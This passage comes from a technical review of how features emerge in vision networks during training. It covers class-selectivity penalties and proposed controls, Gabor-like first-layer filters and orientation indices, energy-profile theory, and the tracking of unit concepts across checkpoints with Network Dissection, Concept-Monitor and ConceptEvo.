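Ranadive and colleagues measured the first directly, and their repeated runs support the second, provided the penalty stays on. The third is much less well supported. Applying the penalty late is a partial control. It shows that the penalty is not harmful at every stage, but the penalty could still have side effects that are worse for an untrained network than for a partly trained one.

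There is good reason to expect the penalty to have side effects. At $\alpha = -20$, an average index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, and a network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. The penalty can therefore be as large as the classification loss at the start of training. Its size alone doesn't explain the timing, because it is also large compared with the classification loss at epoch 5. But by then the network has useful filters and may be able to keep them while lowering its index, whereas an untrained network has to develop its filters under the penalty.

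The network could also lower the index by adding a constant to all of a channel's responses. This has little to do with classes, and the next layer can subtract the constant. But the ReLU does nothing to a channel that always stays above zero. If most channels stayed above zero, modules 4 to 6 would become nearly linear, and the network would learn badly whatever its channels responded to. Leavitt and Morcos's rotation check shows that offsets don't account for all of the reduction in their ResNet-18s, because they subtracted any offset before computing the index. However, those networks had finished training, with $\alpha$ no stronger than −5. In the ResNet-50s, one could check for this problem by counting how often each channel outputs zero.

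A more basic problem is that the penalty may barely measure class selectivity. During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately for each batch, with about 20 images per class for Tiny ImageNet (4,096 images, 200 classes) and 26 for CIFAR-10 (256 images, ten classes). Ranadive and colleagues trained on 1,000 classes in batches of 256, so about 200 of the images in a batch would typically be the only ones of their class. If they also computed the index batch by batch, a channel's "favourite class" was usually the single image it responded to most strongly. A channel that responded to this image three times as strongly as to the average image would score about 0.5, whatever the image showed. The penalty would then discourage channels from responding much more strongly to some images than to others, which they must do to be useful. It did lower class selectivity on the validation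 set, but a penalty on all strong preferences would do that too.

Some of the other results also look like general disruption. Ranadive and colleagues counted how often two networks per condition predicted each class, and found that networks with the early penalty overpredicted a few classes during the first epochs. Rewarding selectivity had the same effect, so both interventions may cause the overprediction through something other than selectivity.

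The early penalty was also harmful in the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, even though selectivity in their modules 4 and 5 does not rise early. Selectivity in module 6 does, and Ranadive and colleagues penalized all three modules together, so the harm may have come from suppressing that early peak. Penalizing only modules 4 and 5 in these networks would show whether the penalty is harmful even when there is no peak to suppress.

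Interventions unrelated to class selectivity can also matter early in training and not late. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) studied weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small and normally improves accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, the test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout training and 7% when it began only at epoch 50, even though the late start still changed the weights. Stopping it after 100 of the 200 epochs did not raise the error. Blurred training images also do more lasting harm early than late. The sensitive period for weight decay lasted tens of epochs, not one, so it is probably not the same phenomenon.

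### A control that would separate the two explanations

The most useful control would be a penalty with the same formula, computed on made-up classes. Each training image would get a random class at the start and keep it, while the network still learned the real labels. This penalty would disturb the channels in much the same way as the real one, but it would not specifically target their preference for real classes. Averages over random groups of images differ less than averages over real classes, so the control penalty's strength would need adjusting until it changed the weights about as much as the real penalty does.

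If a penalty based on made-up classes did as much harm from epoch 0 as one based on the real classes, the cause would be disruption in general. If accuracy stayed normal, the case that the network needs early class selectivity would be much stronger. The test needs many images per class in each batch, because with 256 images and 1,000 classes the two penalties would be almost identical. The ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet would be a good place to start, since its batches are large enough and penalties stronger than about −3.5 lower its accuracy.

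Leavitt and Morcos ran a related control in which they gradually increased the penalty or reward for selectivity over the first five epochs. Penalizing selectivity still did little harm to accuracy or improved it, and rewarding it was slightly less harmful than without the gradual increase. They attribute part of the original harm to a side effect of the reward, which forced the network into poor solutions early in training. But this control can't show whether early selectivity is necessary, because the penalty is at most a fifth of its full strength during the first epoch, so selectivity has time to rise.

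A better test would start the full penalty a few hundred updates into the first epoch, while the selectivity index is still low. If the network needs the rise in selectivity, this should do nearly as much harm as applying the penalty from the first update. If the penalty harms only networks that are still close to their random initialization, most of the harm should disappear.

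## When edge and Gabor-like filters appear in the first layer

The first convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 lies below all four modules in which Ranadive and colleagues measured class selectivity. Its filters work directly on pixels, and in a trained network many of them respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. They are easier to study than deeper channels because displaying a filter's weights as an image shows what it responds to. The published evidence shows only roughly when these edge and stripe filters appear, somewhere in the first few epochs. There is more precise evidence on how the layer as a whole divides its sensitivity between coarse and fine patterns, and a simple theory predicts that this division changes smoothly.

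### Gabor functions and orientation tuning

A Gabor function is a wave that fades out with distance from a centre:

$$g(x,y) = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ are measured from the filter's centre and rotated by an angle $\theta$, which sets the direction of the stripes. The frequency $f$ sets how narrow the stripes are, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch, and $A$ sets its strength. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes within the patch. At $\phi = 0$, a bright stripe runs through the middle, so the filter responds to lines. At $\phi = 90^\circ$, one side is positive and the other negative, so the filter responds to edges. The three-by-three filter with −1, 0, +1 in every row is a crude version of this edge filter.

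Neuroscientists use Gabor functions to describe cells in the primary visual cortex, and they measure how sharply those cells are tuned by showing gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at many angles. The same test works on artificial units. An orientation selectivity index turns the responses into one number. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, define it for a unit with response $r(\theta_k)$ to a grating at angle $\theta_k$ as

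$$OSI = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}, \qquad \tilde r(\theta_k) = r(\theta_k) - \min_j r(\theta_j)$$

Each response becomes an arrow whose length is the response's strength and whose direction is twice the grating's angle. Doubling the angle makes perpendicular gratings point in opposite directions, so equal responses to them cancel. The index is the length of the combined arrow divided by the arrows' total length. A unit that responds at only one angle scores 1. A unit with responses of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees scores 0.5.

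Because the formula subtracts the smallest response, adding a constant to all the responses doesn't change this index, but it lowers the class selectivity index. The subtraction also means that a unit with a tiny preference can get a perfect score. A unit with responses of 10.1, 10, 10 and 10 has an index of 1, although it hardly distinguishes the four gratings.

Mohan and colleagues also shuffle the angles among the responses many times, recomputing the index each time. They count a unit as selective only if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles give an index as high as the real data. This rules out most noise, but a weak and regular preference would still pass. Even an untrained filter usually has some preferred angle, because random weights are never perfectly rotationally symmetric, so it makes sense to compare a trained network with its own untrained state.

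### Deciding whether a filter is Gabor-like

A filter can prefer one angle without looking much like a Gabor function. To check the resemblance, researchers find the Gabor function that best fits the filter's weights and measure how much the two differ.

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted Gabor functions to the filters in an early layer of a network with 11 convolutional layers, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The layer had 64 filters of seven by seven weights, some with more complicated shapes. They kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their fitted functions, and the average correlation of 92.6% excludes the other 16.

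Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in every convolutional layer of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In AlexNet, the median root-mean-square error of the fit was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in the later ones. For comparison, adding about 6% random noise to a perfect Gabor function gave an error of 0.04.

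These errors are harder to interpret than correlations because they depend on the size of the weights. A filter whose weights are all close to zero has a small error whatever its shape, and Hadji and Wildes don't report rescaling the filters first. Small filters are also easy to fit, since a three-by-three grid has only nine weights, barely enough for one stripe and its neighbours. Running the same fit on untrained filters would show how much of the apparent match occurs without training.

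### Snapshots from training

Both groups fitted only fully trained networks. The best-known pictures of filters during training are in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet for 70 epochs, and their pictures show a random selection of channels from each layer after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

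They judged this by eye, and their first snapshot came at the end of epoch 1, after about 10,000 updates (1.3 million images in batches of 128). A filter could have acquired its orientation at any point before that.

Zeiler and Fergus made each picture by finding the training image that excited a channel most and projecting the response back to the pixels, which leaves only the parts of the image that caused it. The pictures therefore do not show the weights directly. Zeiler and Fergus warn that a picture can change abruptly when a different image produces the strongest response. A channel might then seem to change its role suddenly even though its weights have hardly changed.

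Zeiler and Fergus also scaled down any first-layer filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1, because a few filters had grown to dominate the others. The layer might have developed differently without this step.

Raghu and colleagues (2017), cited by Mohan and colleagues, compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end and found that earlier layers settle before later ones. This fits the snapshots, but it is weak evidence of when filters become oriented. Cui and colleagues showed with noisy ResNet-18s that a first layer's responses resemble the pixels under almost any filters, so the layer may look nearly finished before its filters have any clear orientation.

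### Orientation maps in topographic networks

The most direct evidence on orientation selectivity during training comes from a network that is not convolutional. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) built a network in which every position in the image has its own filters. They arranged the units of each layer on a flat sheet and added a term to the loss that pushes neighbouring units towards similar weights. They trained the network for 600 epochs on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories.

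Each first-layer unit's preferred angle was calculated from its responses to gratings at eight angles, combined as in the orientation selectivity index. In the trained network, the preferred angle changed smoothly across the sheet, forming a map much like the one in the visual cortex. The untrained network had no such map, but one appeared in the first epochs of training and stayed stable even as accuracy kept improving.

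A stable map implies that most units keep their preferred angle, so this is the closest thing to a unit-by-unit record of the first layer. However, the smoothness term may hold the units in place, since a unit whose preferred angle moved away from its neighbours' would raise the loss. The term is also necessary for the map to form. In the journal version, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) report that an otherwise identical network without it ended up with a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement, in which neighbouring units preferred unrelated angles.

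The map could also appear later than the edge detectors that make it up. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes a network that learns by predicting its own input. In that network, edge detectors emerged first, and neighbouring units gradually came to prefer similar angles. If Lu and colleagues' network behaves the same way, its units had become oriented by the time the map appeared.

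Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks, but they show those networks' preferred angles only after training. The evidence that edge and Gabor-like filters appear in "the first few epochs" in convolutional networks is therefore mainly the snapshots of Zeiler and Fergus.

### The energy profile of a filter bank

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the first layer as a whole instead of judging one filter at a time. They began by cutting the training images into patches the size of a filter and running a principal component analysis on them. This gives patterns, called principal components, ordered by how much the patches vary along each one. A three-by-three colour patch has 27 values, so there are 27 components. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the strongest components are coarse, such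 as overall brightness, and the weakest are fine stripes and checks.

They then measured how strongly the filters respond to each component. For filters $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and component $u_i$, the energy profile is the list of values $e_i$ given by

$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{\top}u_i)^2$$

An untrained layer has a nearly flat profile, because random filters respond about equally to all components. A trained layer responds most strongly to components of intermediate fineness and weakly to the coarsest and finest ones. To compare two layers, Chowers and Weiss correlated their profiles. These are their results for VGG-11, where CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes and CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities:

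| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The first layer's overall sensitivity to each level of detail is far more repeatable across training runs than its individual filters. When Li and colleagues compared their AlexNets, some filters had no close match in another run. Training appears to fix the overall sensitivity, while chance affects how it is divided among the filters.

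### Random labels and frozen filters

The profile might look this way because it helps the network recognize objects. The coarsest components often reflect the lighting and the finest are often noise, so it would make sense for the network to concentrate on those in between.

Chowers and Weiss present evidence against this explanation. They gave the training images random labels, which the network could only memorize, and the first layer still learned nearly the same profile. There is no obvious reason why the sensitivities that help recognize dogs should also be best for memorizing arbitrary groups of images. In a similar result from Lu and colleagues, a topographic network trained without category labels developed an orientation map much like that of the network trained on categories.

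In the other experiment, Chowers and Weiss trained VGGs of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. The deeper networks reached almost the same accuracy and loss as they did with every layer trained. They therefore don't need a trained first layer for this task, although training every layer reliably produces one.

Part of the reason may be that a random first layer loses little information here. A typical VGG has 64 first-layer filters, each covering a patch of only 27 numbers, so random filters still describe the patch almost completely. Later layers can then recover the information, and edge detectors may well form in them instead. A network for ImageNet often has 64 first-layer filters of seven by seven pixels in three colours, which cover patches of 147 numbers. In that case 64 random filters would discard some of the information, and freezing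 them could be more harmful.

Labels can affect the learned profile if they are closely tied to a component. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much of one component each contained, divided them into ten equal groups and used the groups as classes. For the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles learned from these labels and from random labels fell to around zero. Ordinary classes have almost no correlation with any single component, which is probably why true and random labels usually produce the same profile.

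### How the profile changes with training

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network with one layer of filters and no ReLU. Its output is the sum of all the filters' responses, averaged over the image. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the label.

In this network each component can be followed separately. Let $a_i$ be the overlap between the average filter and component $i$, $\lambda_i^2$ the variance of the patches along that component, and $b_i$ the covariance between the component and the labels. Leaving out constants that are the same for all components, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

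$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \eta\,(b_i - \lambda_i^2 a_i)$$

If $a_i$ starts at zero, then after $t$ steps

$$a_i(t) = \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i^2}\,b_i$$

When the labels have no real connection with the component, $b_i$ is still not exactly zero, because any finite set of images contains some correlation by chance. The typical size of this chance correlation is proportional to $\lambda_i$. The profile is therefore

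$$e_i(t) \approx c\,\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}$$

where $c$ is the same for every component. The full formula also has a term left over from the random starting weights, which is small if those weights are small.

In the first few steps, $e_i$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the filters respond mostly to the strongest, coarsest components. After very many steps, $e_i$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, so the filters amplify each component in inverse proportion to its strength in the images. This is called whitening, and it makes every component contribute equally to the layer's responses.

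Suppose the step size is 0.05 and two components have variances of 10 and 0.1. The table gives their values of $e_i$, scaled so that the strong component ends at 1:

| Steps | Strong component (variance 10) | Weak component (variance 0.1) | Strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.94 | 1 to 3.9 |
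| 1,000 | 1.00 | 9.93 | 1 to 9.9 |

The strong component has almost finished growing after five steps, whereas the weak one keeps growing for hundreds. The weak component overtakes the strong one at about step 21, but both curves are smooth, and there is no threshold at which the filters switch from coarse to fine patterns.

This also explains the peak in real networks. Training stops before the layer has whitened the weakest components, so the layer is most sensitive to those of intermediate strength.

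### Testing the formula on real networks

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with the profiles of trained, non-linear networks, choosing the number of steps $t$ that gave the best fit. The average correlation was 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. For untrained networks it was about 0.1. When they strengthened one component in all the training images, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted.

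Real first layers also partly whiten their input. The colour values of pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5, which random filters leave almost unchanged. Trained filters reduce it to around 0.2, and perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

However, these tests used finished networks, and $t$ was chosen to make the formula match the final profile, not counted from the network's updates. A more demanding test would fit $t$ at a series of checkpoints and see whether it rises steadily with the number of updates.

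A related analysis suggests that the curves could be steeper in deeper networks. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, trained linear networks to reproduce patches of photographs. These networks also learned the strongest components first, but each component followed an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for a while before it rose and levelled off. The number of layers determined how sharp the rise was. The change is still smooth, but a steep S-curve could easily look like a jump if the checkpoints are widely spaced.

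### What the profile leaves out

The energy profile doesn't show when any single filter acquires its orientation, or even whether it has one. Take one filter for vertical stripes, $v$, and one for horizontal stripes of the same width and strength, $h$. Now replace them with the blends $(v+h)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-h)/\sqrt{2}$. The energy profile stays exactly the same, because for every component $u$

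$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v^{\top}u+h^{\top}u)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(v^{\top}u-h^{\top}u)^2=(v^{\top}u)^2+(h^{\top}u)^2$$

Each blend responds equally to vertical and horizontal stripes, so its orientation selectivity index is zero. Two layers can have identical profiles even if one is full of edge detectors and the other has none.

The linear network also can't explain why real first-layer filters prefer many different angles. Its output depends only on the sum of the filters, so every filter receives the same update at every step. After $t$ steps, each filter equals its random starting values plus a change that is the same for all of them. If the starting values are small, the filters end up nearly identical. Something missing from this model must therefore make real filters differ.

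Recording when real filters acquire their orientations would take little storage. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has only 9,408 weights, or about 38 kilobytes, so saving it after every update of an ImageNet epoch would take about 190 megabytes, a tiny fraction of what the whole network would need. One could then calculate each filter's response to gratings directly from its weights and plot its preferred angle and selectivity index after each update. None of the studies of convolutional networks described here did this.

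### Does convolution itself produce oriented filters?

Hadji and Wildes explain oriented filters differently, using the mathematics of convolution, not the images. When the input to a convolution is a regular wave, the output is a wave with the same direction and frequency, and only its height and position can change. Waves are therefore called the eigenfunctions of convolution. A pure wave extends across the whole image, but a filter covers only a small patch. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades towards the edges gives a Gabor-like function. They conclude that such functions are the natural filters for a convolutional network to learn, in every layer and from any data.

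In work by Linsker from 1986, a layered network developed oriented filters from random noise, though it used a different learning rule from the one typically used to train convolutional networks. Natural edges in the training data are therefore not always necessary for oriented filters to form.

Waves are eigenfunctions of every convolutional filter, including random ones, so this property alone can't explain why training tends to produce filters that look like waves. Hadji and Wildes add that a set of Gabor-like filters can represent any input, but so can many other sets. Chowers and Weiss also found that deep networks worked well with random filters frozen in the first layer.

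Some convolutional layers also learn filters with no orientation. In the network of Bertoni and colleagues, a layer with a single filter came before the 64 filters described above. This filter became round, with its strongest weight in the centre, and had a correlation of 93.7% with a standard model of round receptive fields. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, found that networks trained to classify photographs developed oriented filters when their early layers had many units and round filters when they had very few. This makes sense because a single oriented filter would miss edges at most other angles, while a round one responds to all angles alike. Convolution may help to produce oriented filters, but the layer also needs enough filters to cover the different angles.

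The training images also affect which orientations a network is most sensitive to. Benjamin and colleagues measured how much the responses of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 changed when they slightly rotated a striped pattern. Trained networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations in photographs, but untrained networks were not. Training on photographs rotated by 45 degrees increased sensitivity to diagonal stripes. These networks kept some preference for vertical and horizontal, which suggests that the architecture also contributes. In some networks, part of this preference comes from pooling neighbouring responses on a rectangular grid.

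Hadji and Wildes's theory describes the filters that training should end with, but it does not predict when they appear or whether they appear suddenly.

### Orientation tuning in a transformer

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let information pass between all of them from the first layer on. Mohan and colleagues used public checkpoints of one such model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, to track how orientation tuning developed during training. The early layers were the most selective and reached their mature level very early in training, while later layers gradually lost selectivity over many epochs. Compared with the untrained network, the trained network had more orientation-selective neurons in its early and middle layers and was less selective in its deepest layers.

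Early orientation tuning therefore also occurs in networks that are not built from convolutional layers. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the role of convolution, because a vision transformer begins by applying the same weights to every patch, which is itself a simple convolution. Mohan and colleagues report layer averages, so their curves do not show whether individual neurons keep the same preferred angle from one checkpoint to the next.

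## What a channel detects and whether that changes

A deeper channel combines the outputs of many other filters, so looking at its weights reveals very little about what it detects, unlike with a first-layer filter. Researchers instead compare the channel's responses with the known contents of images. Repeating the comparison at several checkpoints shows whether the channel still detects the same thing. In one AlexNet, object detectors began to appear after about one epoch, and some channels later switched from one object to another. Researchers disagree about whether channels detect textures before they detect objects.

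### Labelling a unit by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to label units automatically. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts. These include colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. A texture or scene label covers an entire image, while the other labels mark the pixels that show the concept. The method has four steps for each unit:

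1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's map of responses.
2. Find the threshold that the responses exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the regions that carry each concept's label.

If $M$ contains all the pixels in the unit's regions and $L$ all the pixels with the label, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

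$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they share no pixels. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

A score of 0.04 is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, only about 8% of the unit's strong responses need to fall on the concept. A score of 0.3 requires 46%.

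The scores are low partly because the threshold in step 2 is strict. A unit's regions cover roughly 0.5% of the total area. If sky covered 10%, a unit would score only 0.05 for sky even if all its strong responses fell there. A unit with strong responses scattered at random would score at most about 0.005, so the cut-off is at least eight times the chance level. However, the method takes the best of 1,197 scores, which makes chance matches more likely, especially for concepts with few images.

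Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels, testing only AlexNet units that people had already found interpretable. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the regions of strongest activation highlighted and decided whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones.

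### Why label single units at all?

In a rotation test, Zhou and colleagues randomly blended the units of an AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which removed 80% of its unique detectors. They also tried smaller rotations and found that the larger the rotation, the fewer detectors remained. Ten further full rotations of AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of images of 365 kinds of scene, also caused significant drops in the number of detectors.

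A blend of units can look like a good detector if one checks only the images that activate it most. The top images for one blend that seemed to detect heads were very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, counting positive and negative responses separately.

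Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the overlaps are too low to show that single units represent concepts. Even the best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3, and only a small fraction of a ResNet's units pass the 0.04 cut-off. Up to 37 units in the same network share the label "airplane". Freiesleben also wants evidence that the network uses a unit for its concept. Removing units lowers performance on the related class by only about 8% on average, though in one case the loss was 50%.

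The rotation test doesn't answer this criticism, because it shows only that units match concepts better than blends do, and they could still match them poorly. The low scores are also a practical problem when following a unit through training. If its two best concepts score 0.050 and 0.049, a tiny change in its weights can swap its label.

### Unit histories in an AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, using checkpoints from its training to recognize scenes from Places205. Detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear after just over one epoch, at about 10,000 iterations of the usual 300,000.

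Unit 138 detected snowy mountains early, at iteration 2,446, but this need not contradict this date, because "snowy mountain" is probably a scene label, not an object label. The concept may also be easy to match roughly, since a unit that responds to large white areas with dark edges would already overlap with many snowy mountains.

Two other units detected roads at first, but unit 74 later detected cars and unit 108 later detected airplanes. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so the strongest responses may have moved from the ground to the vehicle. The label would then have changed once the responses overlapped more with vehicles than with roads, even if they had shifted gradually.

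In this network, Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units pass from one category of concept to another, for instance by detecting textures or materials before objects or parts. However, they give the histories of only six units. These can show that some units change roles, but the researchers don't report how many of the 256 changed labels during training.

### Retraining for a new task

Zhou and colleagues counted how many units kept their concept during fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns a new task. When they continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. When they started with a network trained on scenes and continued with ImageNet, 135 did.

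Most of the units that changed kept some visual likeness to their old role. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 changed units of the network that moved from ImageNet to scenes:

| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear likeness | 8 |

Two units that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. A third changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and in between its label was "white" and then "crystalline".

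A unit would plausibly keep some of its old preferences, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. A filter that already responds to brown, four-legged shapes needs less change to detect horses than to detect lamps. But two concepts can count as similar if they share a colour, texture, shape or object type, so a unit's old and new concepts could be similar by chance. Pairing each old concept with a randomly chosen new one would show how often to expect this.

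Counting how many labels differ between two late checkpoints from ordinary training would give a second baseline, showing how much of the change comes from the new task. Every unit is labeled with its best-scoring concept, even if the score is too low for the unit to count as a detector, and low-scoring labels can change easily. If 40 of the 256 labels changed without a new task, the new task would explain far fewer than 117 changes.

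### Three checkpoints of a ResNet-18

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) followed a ResNet-18 through 40 epochs of training on 365,000 images from Places365. They labelled its neurons with CLIP-Dissect, a method that doesn't need images with marked regions. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each word fits each image. A neuron's label is the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses across many images.

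Concept-Monitor also places every neuron on a map of meanings. CLIP turns each word $w_i$ into a list of numbers $f(w_i)$, such that words with related meanings have similar lists. The position of neuron $n$ is a weighted average of these lists:

$$u_n = \sum_i \lambda_i f(w_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between the neuron and word $i$. The constant $T$, set to 0.01, determines how much weight goes to the best-fitting words. A second program then flattens the positions into a two-dimensional picture.

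Khan and colleagues show the network at the end of epochs 0, 10 and 39. They report that after the first epoch, all the neurons in the last group of layers detected lines, patterns and textures. Neuron 168, for example, had the label "zigzagged". Clear detectors of objects and scenes appeared only later, and the neurons spread out across the map. Neurons 114 and 168 reached their final positions early and stayed there for the last 30 epochs.

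Most neurons in this group never get a clear label, so a claim about "all" of them is strong. In networks trained this way, on average about 106 of the group's 512 neurons passed the similarity threshold at the end of training. A neuron below the threshold still has a best-fitting word, but the word may describe it badly.

Training doesn't always shift neurons from detecting textures to detecting objects. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 to detect a disease in photographs of the retina, the number of object and scene detectors fell, while the number of texture and material detectors stayed the same or rose. The important signs in these photographs are small dots and patterns, so detecting objects is of little use.

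### A shared map for several networks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, built a map on which they could place neurons from different networks and epochs. Their method, ConceptEvo, begins with a fully trained VGG19 and finds the ten images that excite each neuron most. Neurons that share many of these images get nearby positions. ConceptEvo then gives each image a position $v_x$, chosen so that each neuron lies close to the average of its top images. To place a neuron from another network, it averages the positions of that neuron's own top images:

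$$v_n = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x \in X_n} v_x$$

where $X_n$ is the set of top images that have a position on the map.

Park and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the resulting groups. Each of 260 participants saw sets of six neurons, illustrated by image patches, with five from one group and one random intruder. Agreement was 0.90 for neurons from one trained network and 0.86 for neurons from different networks and epochs, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

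The method was applied to VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, all trained on ImageNet. During training, one neuron in InceptionV3 responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. What it detected seems to have changed from a simple pattern to part of an animal, though a dark area was present at every stage.

To find out whether such changes matter for classification, Park and colleagues estimated how much each neuron's change helped the network recognize a class. They then gave groups of neurons their responses from an earlier epoch and measured the loss of accuracy. Undoing the changes with the highest estimated importance reduced accuracy the most, and undoing those with the lowest sometimes improved it. Some loss would occur even if the old responses were equally informative, because the later layers have adapted to the new ones,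 but this adaptation doesn't explain why the estimates predict which changes matter most.

They also measured the diversity of concepts in each network by the differential entropy of the neurons' positions, which is higher when the positions are more spread out. These are the values for VGG16, with the approximate accuracy on its training images:

| Epoch | Diversity | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
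| 0 | 1.10 | not reported |
| 5 | 1.90 | about 25% |
| 21 | 2.06 | about 50% |
| 207 | 2.09 | about 75% |

About 80% of the total rise in diversity took place by epoch 5, long before the network reached its final accuracy. The individual neurons kept moving, however. Their average distance from one checkpoint to the next was 0.000208 between epochs 5 and 21 and 0.000290 between epochs 21 and 207, even though diversity hardly changed in the second period.

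A network's overall mix of concepts can therefore settle while single neurons keep changing. The second period lasted more than ten times as long as the first, so neurons changed much less per epoch. Some of this change may be noise, because replacing one of a neuron's ten top images is enough to move the neuron.

Diversity can also collapse when the learning rate is too high. When Park and colleagues trained a VGG16 with five times the usual learning rate, diversity fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to −1.80 at epoch 13. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer came to respond to backgrounds, and another 40 epochs of training did not restore the lost concepts. An InceptionV3 trained with too high a learning rate had a milder drop, from 1.82 to 1.32, and then recovered to 1.80.

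### Do textures come before objects?

Khan and colleagues describe a stage in which neurons detect lines and textures, but Zhou and colleagues found no progression from detecting textures to detecting objects. The first result is more intuitive and easy to attribute to both studies. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) cites Bau and colleagues for the finding that convolutional networks learn low-level features earlier in training, but the checkpoint study in Bau and colleagues' paper reports no such order.

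The checkpoints of the two networks fit together better than the conclusions do. Both groups used batches of 256 images, so one epoch of the ResNet-18 took about 1,426 iterations. Putting the observations in order gives this sequence:

| Iterations | Images processed | Network | What the units detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,426 | 365,000 | ResNet-18 | lines, patterns and textures |
| 2,446 | 626,000 | AlexNet | snowy mountains, in one unit |
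| about 10,000 | 2.6 million | AlexNet | the first objects and parts |
| about 15,700 | 4.0 million | ResNet-18 | objects and scenes as well |

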